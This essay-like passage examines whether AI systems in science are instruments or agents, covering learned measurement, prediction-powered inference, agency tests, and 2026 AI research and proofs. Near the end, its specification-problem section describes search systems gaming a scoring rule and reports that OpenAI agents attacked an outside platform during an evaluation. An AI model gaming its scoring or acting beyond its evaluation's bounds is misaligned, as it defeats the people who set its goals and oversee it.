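If 60% of a model's outputs are true and the user judges them correctly 90% of the time, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%, of the outputs the user accepts are true. A user with good judgment can therefore form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. If the user judges correctly only 60% of the time, the figure drops to 69%, and if the user guesses at random, it is 60%.

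This is also the main weakness of Rathkopf's answer. Rathkopf acknowledges that scientists can build reliable workflows only for subjects they already know a lot about. A filter is likely to be weakest where scientists know least, because a surprising output there could be either a mistake or a discovery. Doboszewski and Elder similarly think that astronomers should trust machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks, and they see little need for interpretable models where such checks exist.

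Duede is probably right that scientists can't rely on a learned model by itself in the way they rely on a Geiger counter, but that doesn't mean they need a new kind of justification. They can compare the model's outputs with independent evidence, much as early astronomers compared telescopes. This works only when such evidence is available, which is a serious practical limit.

### Inference inside the measurement

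An ordinary measurement comes before its interpretation. A thermometer reads 39 °C, and a doctor then decides whether the patient has a fever. The doctor may also know that the thermometer is accurate to 0.1 °C and allow for that. This uncertainty limits what the doctor can conclude, but it doesn't change what the thermometer measures.

Žliobaitė argues in *AI in Science* that a learned instrument moves part of the inference into the measurement. Suppose a model estimates a person's age from a photograph. Its developers choose the training photographs, the kind of model and the errors that count most during training. If most of the people in the photographs spent their lives indoors, the model may overestimate the age of a 40-year-old farmer with wrinkles. The inference from wrinkles to age is already part of the number the model produces, not a step that someone adds afterwards.

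A learned model also adds uncertainty about what is being measured. When a model estimates age, users have to ask how precise the estimate is and whether it measures age or something correlated with age, such as time in the sun. Repeating the measurement won't answer the second question. Žliobaitė adds that the people who could answer it are often not the ones using the model. Computer scientists may train a medical imaging model that doctors then use without seeing all the training data or knowing where the model fails. Methods for explaining a model's outputs help only partly, because they usually show which features of an image mattered, not whether the measurement is valid for the user's purpose.

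### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and the cases it was trained and tested on. It is dangerous because the model can become less accurate while its reported test score stays the same. For example, in a colder forest where pines grow half as fast, the forester's formula would estimate every pine at about half its real age. The output would give no warning of the error, since the formula itself hasn't changed.

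Some shifts change the cases, as when face masks hid features that a recognition program needed. Others leave the cases looking much the same but change the relationship between input and answer, as in the colder forest. Chemical sensors can also drift, so that the same air produces a different reading a year later.

Physical instruments can also lose accuracy in new conditions. A pendulum clock that keeps good time in London runs slow near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. But physicists can use the theory of the pendulum to calculate how slow it will run and correct for it in advance. Users of a learned model usually need new measurements to find out how large its errors are in new conditions.

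### Equally accurate models that measure different things

Distribution shift can also make two good models disagree. Žliobaitė (2026) proposes a test for this, called measurement stability, in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* A measurement is stable if all the models that a training procedure could reasonably have produced give about the same value for the same observation, in every setting where the quantity being measured hasn't changed. Developers can't establish this by testing one model, however thoroughly, because stability depends on agreement between models.

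An invented example shows why accuracy doesn't guarantee it. Two models estimate the air temperature on a winter day and a summer day:

| | Winter | Summer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 0 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| Model A | 2 °C | 28 °C | 26 °C |
| Model B | −2 °C | 32 °C | 34 °C |

Each model is wrong by 2 °C on both days, so they have the same average error. But a scientist who used them to study the seasons would get very different results, because model A makes the climate look milder than it is and model B makes it look more extreme.

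Žliobaitė found a similar pattern in real data, using a public dataset of air-quality readings. Žliobaitė trained two models on an early period to infer the temperature from partly different sets of sensors, then tested them on a later period, after a gap. The models had similar errors, gave similarly accurate estimates of their own uncertainty, and got worse at a similar rate when Žliobaitė added noise to the inputs, so either would have been acceptable by the usual standards. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, which random noise wouldn't explain.

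This is a small demonstration, with one dataset and two models whose sensors Žliobaitė chose for the purpose. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Two cheap thermometers may disagree in the same way, but people can recalibrate them if someone has a better thermometer. Recalibrating a model is much harder when it measures something that nobody can measure directly.

Both models in the experiment were linear, which means that they multiplied each sensor's reading by a fixed number and added up the results. Anyone could read the formulas, so the disagreement had nothing to do with opacity. This matters for Duede's argument because it shows that making a model transparent wouldn't by itself make its measurements stable. Žliobaitė recommends training several models, comparing them, and preferring a procedure whose models agree, even if they are slightly less accurate.

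### Correcting a model with a random sample

Scientists often want an average, such as the share of galaxies that have spiral arms, and don't need every individual answer to be right. In that case they can use a model without trusting it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines a model's predictions on many cases with a small number of careful checks:

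estimate = mean prediction on all cases + mean of (truth − prediction) on a random, hand-checked sample

The checks show how far the predictions are off on average, and the method then removes that error from the total.

Suppose a survey has photographed 101,000 galaxies. Astronomers pick 1,000 at random and classify them by eye, and a model classifies all 101,000. Among the 100,000 unchecked galaxies, the model labels 30% as spirals. Among the 1,000 checked ones, it labels 310 as spirals, or 31%, while the astronomers find 260, or 26%. In the checked group, the model wrongly labels 70 galaxies as spirals and misses 20 that are.

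1. The average of truth minus prediction is (20 − 70) / 1,000 = −0.05, so the model's figure is 5 percentage points too high.
2. The corrected estimate is 30% − 5% = 25%.
3. The margin of error has one part for the checked sample and one for the unchecked galaxies. In the checked sample, truth and prediction differ in 90 cases out of 1,000, which gives the differences a variance of 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of the predictions on the unchecked galaxies is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
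4. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.0875 / 1,000 + 0.21 / 100,000), or about 1.9 percentage points.

The astronomers could also have used the model alone or the hand checks alone:

| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | ±0.3 |
| Hand checks alone | 26% | ±2.7 |
| Model corrected by hand checks | 25% | ±1.9 |

The model alone gives by far the most precise estimate, but its estimate is wrong. Its margin of 0.3 points covers only the chance involved in which galaxies the survey photographed, and doesn't include the model's mistakes. Classifying another million galaxies would shrink the margin without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

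The other two estimates are sound, but the corrected one is more precise. The astronomers would have to classify about 2,100 galaxies by hand to match its margin of 1.9 points without the model. The model therefore saves them about 1,100 checks, even though it misclassifies 9% of galaxies.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with known answers, hiding most of the answers and then comparing the method's results with the truth. To show that more than 20% of galaxies in one collection were spirals, they needed 189 hand-checked galaxies with the method and 449 without it. In another test, they used AlphaFold's predictions to study whether chemical modifications are more common in the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. They needed 316 checked cases with the method and 799 without it. The uncorrected predictions greatly exaggerated the link. The savings were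 smaller in a study of gene activity, where they needed 764 checks with the method and 900 without it.

The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it is just as valid for an opaque neural network as for a formula with one parameter. It would also correct both temperature models in the earlier example if someone used a good thermometer to check a random sample of winter days and of summer days. The method generalises a technique that statisticians already used in survey sampling, so its justification is not a new kind. Scientists rely on the random sample. This is a good reply to Duede, at least for averages.

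### When the correction works

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, set out three conditions for the basic method:

- *The checked cases come from the same population as the rest.* In the simplest version, this means picking them at random. If the astronomers check only bright galaxies, they learn how the model errs on bright galaxies, and the correction may be wrong for faint ones.
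- *Nobody trained the model on the checked cases.* A model usually does better on examples it has already seen, so reusing them makes its errors look too small and the margin too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with data on house prices.
- *The model's inputs are available for every case.* If some photographs are missing, the model can't make a prediction for those galaxies.

The hand checks must also be right, since the method treats them as the truth. If the astronomers mistake some smooth galaxies for spirals, the corrected estimate will include their mistake. The simple formula for the margin of error also needs a reasonably large sample.

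Even when the conditions hold, using a model can make an estimate less precise. Suppose the galaxy model labelled galaxies as spirals by tossing a coin. The corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its margin would be about 4.1 points, compared with 2.7 from the hand checks alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a number λ. If λ is 1, the method is the same as before, and if λ is 0, it uses only the hand checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable λ makes the estimate at least as precise as the one from hand checks alone. In the original galaxy example, the best value is about 0.74, which reduces the margin from 1.9 points to 1.7.

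Distribution shift can make an old correction useless. Suppose the survey moves on to fainter galaxies, whose spiral arms are harder to see. The model again labels 30% as spirals, but in every 1,000 galaxies it now wrongly adds only 20 spirals and misses 70, so the true share is about 35%. Anyone who kept subtracting 5 points would report 25%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected 30%. The remedy is to check a new random sample whenever the cases may have changed.

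The method also can't show whether a particular label is correct. Of the 310 checked galaxies that the model labelled as spirals, 70 were not, so each spiral label has a 23% chance of being wrong. An astronomer who wants to spend a night of telescope time on a galaxy labelled as a spiral should look at its photograph first.

These conditions are harder to meet for AlphaFold and GNoME than for galaxies. Biologists can correct an average across proteins whose structures they know, but those are not a random sample of all proteins. Chemists could try to synthesize a random sample of the compounds on GNoME's list, but a failed recipe doesn't prove that a compound is unstable, so they still wouldn't know the true answer for many of them.

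## Whether AI systems that do research are agents

The galaxy model in the last example labels whatever photographs astronomers give it. Other AI systems also decide what to do next. They can propose a hypothesis, write code to test it, read the result and try something else. These systems are the hardest cases for the instrument view, because on that view AI in science is not an agent.

A chess program is an agent in the weak sense, because it picks moves that lead towards checkmate and adjusts to its opponent's replies. It is not an agent in the strong sense, because it has no goals of its own, can't give reasons and can't be held responsible. If a player secretly uses one in a tournament, for example, the organisers ban the player.

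### A test for the weak sense

It can be hard to tell whether a system is acting towards a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but only by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

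Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it aims 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse aims left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.30, so it should aim right. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Then its chance is only 0.30 if it aims right and 0.70 if it aims left. A real mouse that has had time to learn this will aim away from the cheese to reach it, while a clockwork mouse will keep heading right.

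By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process of many programs as an agent, but usually not the finished program, because its parameters no longer change.

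Including the design process helps explain where a system's apparent goals come from, but it makes nearly everything an agent. Even a telescope would count, because its makers would have ground the lenses differently if glass bent light the other way. A more useful question for the instrument view is whether a system adapts while scientists are using it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that two diagrams of the causes and effects in essentially the same situation can give different answers, and the method is hard to apply to real systems. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. The test therefore works better as a thought experiment for comparing systems than as a way to detect agents.

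### Seven systems

| System | Suppose that... | What happens | Weak agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Astronomers use its images differently | It produces the same images | No |
| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | It keeps switching the heater on | No |
| AlphaFold | Biologists use its predictions differently | It predicts the same structures | No |
| Materials search loop | Calculations reject the crystals it favoured | It retrains and picks others | Yes |
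| AlphaProof | Lean rejects a step it used to accept | It learns to use other steps | Yes, while it trains |
| AlphaEvolve | The scoring rule changes | It keeps different programs | Yes |
| Multi-agent research system | A method stops working | It changes its plan | Usually |

The learned model inside a materials search loop like GNoME's would fail the test by itself, as AlphaFold does. The loop passes because the results of its choices affect what it chooses next.

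AlphaProof can adapt to a problem while working on it. According to Kohli, it kept training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It generated variations of the contest problems and learned from proving them until it could solve the originals. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for algorithms. People give it a problem written as code and a way to score the answers. Language models write many candidate programs, and AlphaEvolve uses the best as starting points for the next round. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

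Multi-agent research systems are harder to classify by this test because the parameters of their language models usually stay fixed during use. The systems can still adapt, since the result of each action becomes part of the model's next input. If a researcher tells such a system that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it will usually choose another command. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents for much the same reason: people usually behave differently when told that the consequences of their actions have changed.

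A critic could reply that the model follows one fixed rule that maps text to actions, and that the warning is just more text. This is the kind of ambiguity that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* criticizes. But one could describe a person's brain in the same way, and the description would not help predict what the person will do when circumstances change.

### The sniffer dog

Customs officers use dogs to find drugs in luggage. These dogs pass the test, since one will learn to look for explosives instead if its handler starts rewarding it for that. But the officers still use the dog as an instrument, because it detects something they can't, they can measure how often it is wrong, and they decide whether to open the suitcase. Nobody holds the dog responsible if they search an innocent traveller.

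The dog can be both an agent and an instrument, because "agent" describes what it is and "instrument" describes what people use it for. So the instrument view is wrong that the two are alternatives, at least in the weak sense of "agent". Even if scientists use a system as an instrument, it may still be an agent.

A dog also needs different checks from a smoke detector. It may learn to sit whenever its handler slows down beside a suitcase the handler suspects, if sitting earns it a reward. A careful trainer tests the dog with drugs hidden in places the handler doesn't know about. Anyone who uses an agent as an instrument has to consider what it has learned to do for its reward, as well as ordinary measurement errors.

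### Co-Scientist and Robin

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that was already choosing its own experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would help decide between them, ran them and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam could work on only one kind of problem, while systems built on language models can work on many.

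AI Co-Scientist and Robin, which both appeared in *Nature* in 2026, are of this more general kind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that Co-Scientist directs many smaller agents, which propose, criticise, rank and try to improve hypotheses. It also describes two tests.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. They had not yet published the answer when, in 2024, he described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was his team's hypothesis, that some of these superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Surprised, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

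This is impressive evidence that Co-Scientist can generate a good hypothesis, but Penadés had already chosen the problem and described it well, and his team had done the experiments that made it possible to recognise the right answer.

The other test looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. Five drugs is a very small sample. If exactly two of them work and the five are divided at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that both will be among Co-Scientist's three.

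Robin comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. Ghareeb and colleagues, who built it, asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then suggested drugs and a way to test them. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and used the results to suggest further experiments and drugs. It identified ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma, as a promising candidate. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

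Robin is a clearer case of a weak agent than Co-Scientist because its later suggestions depended on what had happened to real cells. In the liver study, Co-Scientist's agents responded to each other's criticism, but they made their choices before the laboratory results came in.

### Claude's search for unusual enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a biological discovery by its AI model Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* gives the main steps:

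1. Researchers told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) that nobody had characterised.
2. About 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours.
3. The agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems down to 20 and wrote a report on each.
4. They noticed an enzyme, found mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, whose gene is next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats.
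5. Anthropic's scientists made the system in a laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs.

Nobody yet knows what the system does, so it is too early to call it a gene-editing tool. It may also not be entirely new to science. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The agents could still have found the system independently, much as Co-Scientist reached Penadés's unpublished hypothesis.

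The most important word in the researchers' instruction is probably "interesting". People chose the family of enzymes, but the agents decided which enzymes in it deserved attention. A biologist who searches with Foldseek, by contrast, supplies a particular protein and gets back others with a similar shape.

In an earlier experiment, an agent used scientific instruments itself. According to Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* (2026), Anthropic had Claude design small proteins to bind to 15 target molecules. People chose the targets and wrote a general protocol. Claude then researched each target, decided where a protein should attach, and ran specialist models to create and filter the designs.

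Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing how Claude had ranked them. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (about 27%) bound to their target. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked, but all 90 designs for the other target failed. No human experts did the same task with the same tools and budget, so the experiment can't show whether Claude is better than human experts. But it complicates Kohli's picture of a tool in scientists' hands, because Claude used the specialist models itself for most of the work.

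### Research inside OpenAI

These discoveries are successes that companies chose to publicise, so they don't show how often research agents fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed in the company's own AI research. In October 2026 they completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

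Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

Researchers at OpenAI still make most of the larger decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August agents had taken on more work at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning. People set the priorities and judged the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

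OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they mostly credited people, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

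### The proofs of 2026

Kohli wrote that AI had not yet solved any grand challenge in mathematics, though he thought it was "only a matter of time". That happened less than a year later, in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics.

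In September another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on computing. People had decided to try the remaining Millennium problems after hearing rumours that two had already been solved.

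OpenAI followed this in October with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the proof holds in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had previously proved that conjecture only in three dimensions or fewer.

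On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

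Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, the language that AlphaProof uses. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians had certified it by the next day. They confirmed that the statement in the code was the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions, and several independent programs checked the reasoning.

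It is important to check that the code matches the intended statement, because Lean verifies only what someone has written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

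### Is a proof a pattern in data?

The instrument view begins with the claim that AI finds patterns in data, but a pattern is exactly what mathematicians already had. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of the zeta function's zeros, and every one was on the line. This was not a proof, because a pattern can hold for a long time and then fail. For example, the formula

*n*² + *n* + 41

gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39. At *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A proof has to rule out such an exception for infinitely many cases, and no amount of data can do that.

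A defender of Kohli could say that the patterns are in the mathematical literature. A language model learns from other proofs which steps tend to work, much as AlphaFold learns from known structures. Some evidence supports this. In October OpenAI solved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof combines many things "that people had toyed with". But his first impression is that the November proof uses completely different ideas.

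A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how a model found it, even if the model relied on learned patterns. The proof checker Lean would accept the same steps if someone had found them by tossing coins. Biologists, by contrast, believe a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold partly because its earlier predictions were accurate.

Kohli describes this work better elsewhere in the essay, when he writes that many of the hardest scientific problems are "at their core, search and reasoning problems". That description fits theorem proving well, but it makes AI sound less like a telescope, since astronomers reason after they have looked.

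AI systems don't always keep to the question either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a new result about the zeta function instead, offered to write it up and recommended that a human expert check it. Although this still falls well short of posing the Riemann hypothesis, which is Hassabis's standard, Claude had found a result worth publishing that nobody had asked for.

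### Goals and reasons

In all these cases, people chose the general goal, such as which disease, enzyme or theorem to work on, and did much of the physical work. According to Bot Mutiny, human scientists do all the experiments at Anthropic's laboratory. Google DeepMind calls its agents "conjecture machines" because they can produce ideas far faster than laboratories can test them.

This is good evidence that people still direct research, but the systems could still be weak agents. A junior researcher may work on a problem that a professor chose and send samples to someone else for testing, but still decides what to try and changes course when something fails.

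The fact that a system works on whatever problem someone gives it is more relevant to the strong sense of agency. Such a system doesn't obviously have ends of its own, and nobody can hold it responsible as they can a researcher. These systems do much better at giving reasons. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a complete set of reasons, which is more than most experts can offer for their opinions.

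Outside mathematics, a system's stated reasons may have little to do with the evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines more than 25,000 runs by research agents in eight areas of science. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required working something out, such as which ions were in a chemical sample that was only large enough for a limited number of tests.

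Researchers used an AI model to label each step in an agent's record as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a revised belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained at least one result that it didn't use. In 71% it never revised a belief, and in only 7% it used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis.

Better instructions and software around the model didn't help much. The model's reasoning ability explained about 41% of the differences in success that the analysis could account for, while the surrounding software explained 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with a task that involved predicting properties with machine learning, but in the harder chemistry tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

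These findings matter for Kenton and colleagues' test because an agent that ignores a result would have done the same thing had the result been different. At that point it is behaving more like the clockwork mouse. An agent can also pass the test in one part of its work and fail it in another. For instance, it might fix a bug in its code as soon as an error message appears but keep a hypothesis that the data contradict.

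The study has limits, however. Ignoring one result during a long run may not matter, especially in a procedural task. The rate was lower in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%) than in procedural ones (82%). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much weaker than those behind the proofs of late 2026. Ríos-García and colleagues found that stronger models got better results without reasoning in a noticeably different way, but that may not be true of the newest models.

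### The specification problem

Kohli calls it a "specification problem" when an agent finds a solution that breaks an assumption its users never wrote down. Suppose scientists want the fastest possible program for sorting a list of positive numbers. They let a system like AlphaEvolve search for one, and score each candidate on three things:

- The output has as many numbers as the input.
- The numbers never decrease from left to right.
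- The program is fast.

A program that outputs only zeros meets all three conditions and is extremely fast. Nobody had specified that the output must contain the original numbers, because no human programmer would need to be told. The scientists might then add a check that the output has the same total as the input. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a program could output 0, 0, 6 and still pass.

One would expect this from a system that passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because such a system adapts to how its actions affect the score, including effects that nobody intended. The sniffer dog that sits whenever its handler slows down has found the same kind of solution.

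Kohli is right that the specification problem gives people an essential job, because someone has to say what would count as a good answer. But people can set the goal and still lose control of the result if they can't tell whether the system has met the goal in the way they meant. The danger is greatest when the agent can act outside the program that scores it. Unlike any telescope or thermometer, OpenAI agents attacked an outside platform during an evaluation in July 2026, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August.

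## Whether accurate prediction gives understanding

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts how a particle physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will produce or what a protein does. It would transform science, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

Scientists using the oracle would still need a way to decide what to ask it. A chemist looking for a better battery could ask about any material, but would have to name the candidates one at a time. Someone who knew why certain materials store energy well could skip most of the list. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that even finding the best possible battery material wouldn't count as understanding if chemists couldn't use the principles behind it elsewhere.

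Not everyone has thought this matters to science. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who did much of the early work on scientific explanation, regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of research. If he was right, the oracle would fail only to give people a feeling of satisfaction.

### A criterion for understanding

The philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, tie understanding to an ability that other people can observe. Their criterion has two parts:

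- Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in a qualitative way, without doing exact calculations.

The equation for the cooling cup of coffee is intelligible in this sense. It sets the rate of cooling at one tenth of the gap between the coffee and the room. Without calculating anything, a physicist can see that the coffee cools fastest at the start and never gets colder than the room. The physicist can also tell that iced tea will warm up, quickly at first and then more slowly, which a table of temperatures for every cup of hot coffee ever poured wouldn't show.

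Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the scientists and can change over time. Lord Kelvin thought people understood a subject in physics only if they could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise it. De Regt and Dieks treat models and pictures as tools that help some scientists see what follows from a theory.

An intelligible theory can still be wrong. De Regt later required that an explanation also fit the evidence and be consistent, according to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The oracle's predictions would fit the evidence perfectly, but they wouldn't give anyone a theory.

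### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

Biologists had a general theory of folding long before AlphaFold. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces it to Christian Anfinsen's 1961 experiment, which showed that a protein's sequence determines its shape, with some important exceptions. The protein settles into an arrangement with low energy. Biologists can draw rough conclusions from this theory. For example, amino acids that repel water tend to gather inside a protein, so a mutation that puts a water-attracting one there will probably cause trouble. But nobody can use the theory to work out a protein's whole shape in their head.

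AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but King notes that it doesn't explicitly derive the shape from a compact theory of folding. Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold an oracle for this reason. They think it could help people understand proteins in future but doesn't do so directly.

AlphaFold may still have learned some of the physics. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) present evidence that it has learned an approximate energy function, a rule that assigns an energy to every possible shape of a protein. On their account, related sequences lead AlphaFold to roughly the right region of possible shapes, and the energy function helps it find the lowest-energy shape there.

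*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experiments on the routes that proteins take as they fold. The programs captured some information about these routes, but predicted them less well than a trivial classifier that used features such as chain length.

Both findings could be correct. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) concludes that AlphaFold's energy function probably resembles the real one only near the lowest energies. That may be enough to tell a good final shape from a bad one, but not to describe how a protein folds, because folding starts far from the final shape.

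The physicist Walker writes in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that living things use. Meteorites contain many others, and the data needed to train a model on proteins made from those don't exist. A full theory of folding ought to cover these proteins too, since the same physics would apply to them.

*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests there may be limits to how far anyone can reduce protein folding to a simpler description, so there may be no simple theory to find. It also argues that AlphaFold 2 itself understands protein biochemistry to some extent, in the sense that understanding is modelling what depends on what. But it treats human understanding as a separate question.

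The shape of an enzyme may explain why one drug fits it and another doesn't, even if nobody knows how the enzyme folded. AlphaFold is therefore probably more useful for understanding what proteins do than why they fold.

### Microscope, muse and agent

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new. They used the answers and published examples to distinguish three roles.

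A *computational microscope* gives people data that experiments can't yet provide. For example, a simulation of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to the protein. This gave researchers ways to analyse such molecules without running a full simulation.

A *resource of inspiration* produces a surprising result that people turn into an idea. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as a familiar process from acid-base chemistry, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another. Chemists can now apply the idea to other substances under pressure without running a simulation.

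An *agent of understanding* would take this last step by itself. Krenn and colleagues found no examples in 2022, but they proposed a test in which a machine teaches a theory to a human student and a referee then questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Language models can now explain textbook science fluently, so the test is probably demanding only if the theory is new. Krenn and Champion add that the test can't be used on a large scale, and that the phrase "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to an algorithm.

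AI used as a computational microscope or a source of inspiration fits the instrument view because people still do the understanding, but an AI that was itself an agent of understanding would not fit.

### What physicists learned from Theseus

Krenn uses computers to design experiments with photons, the particles of light, and this work shows how a program's design can make its results easier to learn from. Early programs described each experiment as a sequence of optical parts, and physicists could need weeks or months to work out why a design worked. Krenn and others built the program Theseus after reading de Regt, and Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*.

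Theseus represents an experiment as a graph. Each dot is a path for photons, and each line joining two dots is a source that may send a pair of photons down those paths. Every line has a weight, which can be negative. The program works as follows:

1. It starts with every possible line. In one problem with six paths, there were 135.
2. It adjusts the weights until the experiment produces something very close to the desired quantum state.
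3. It deletes a line and adjusts the weights again. If the smaller graph still works, it deletes another.
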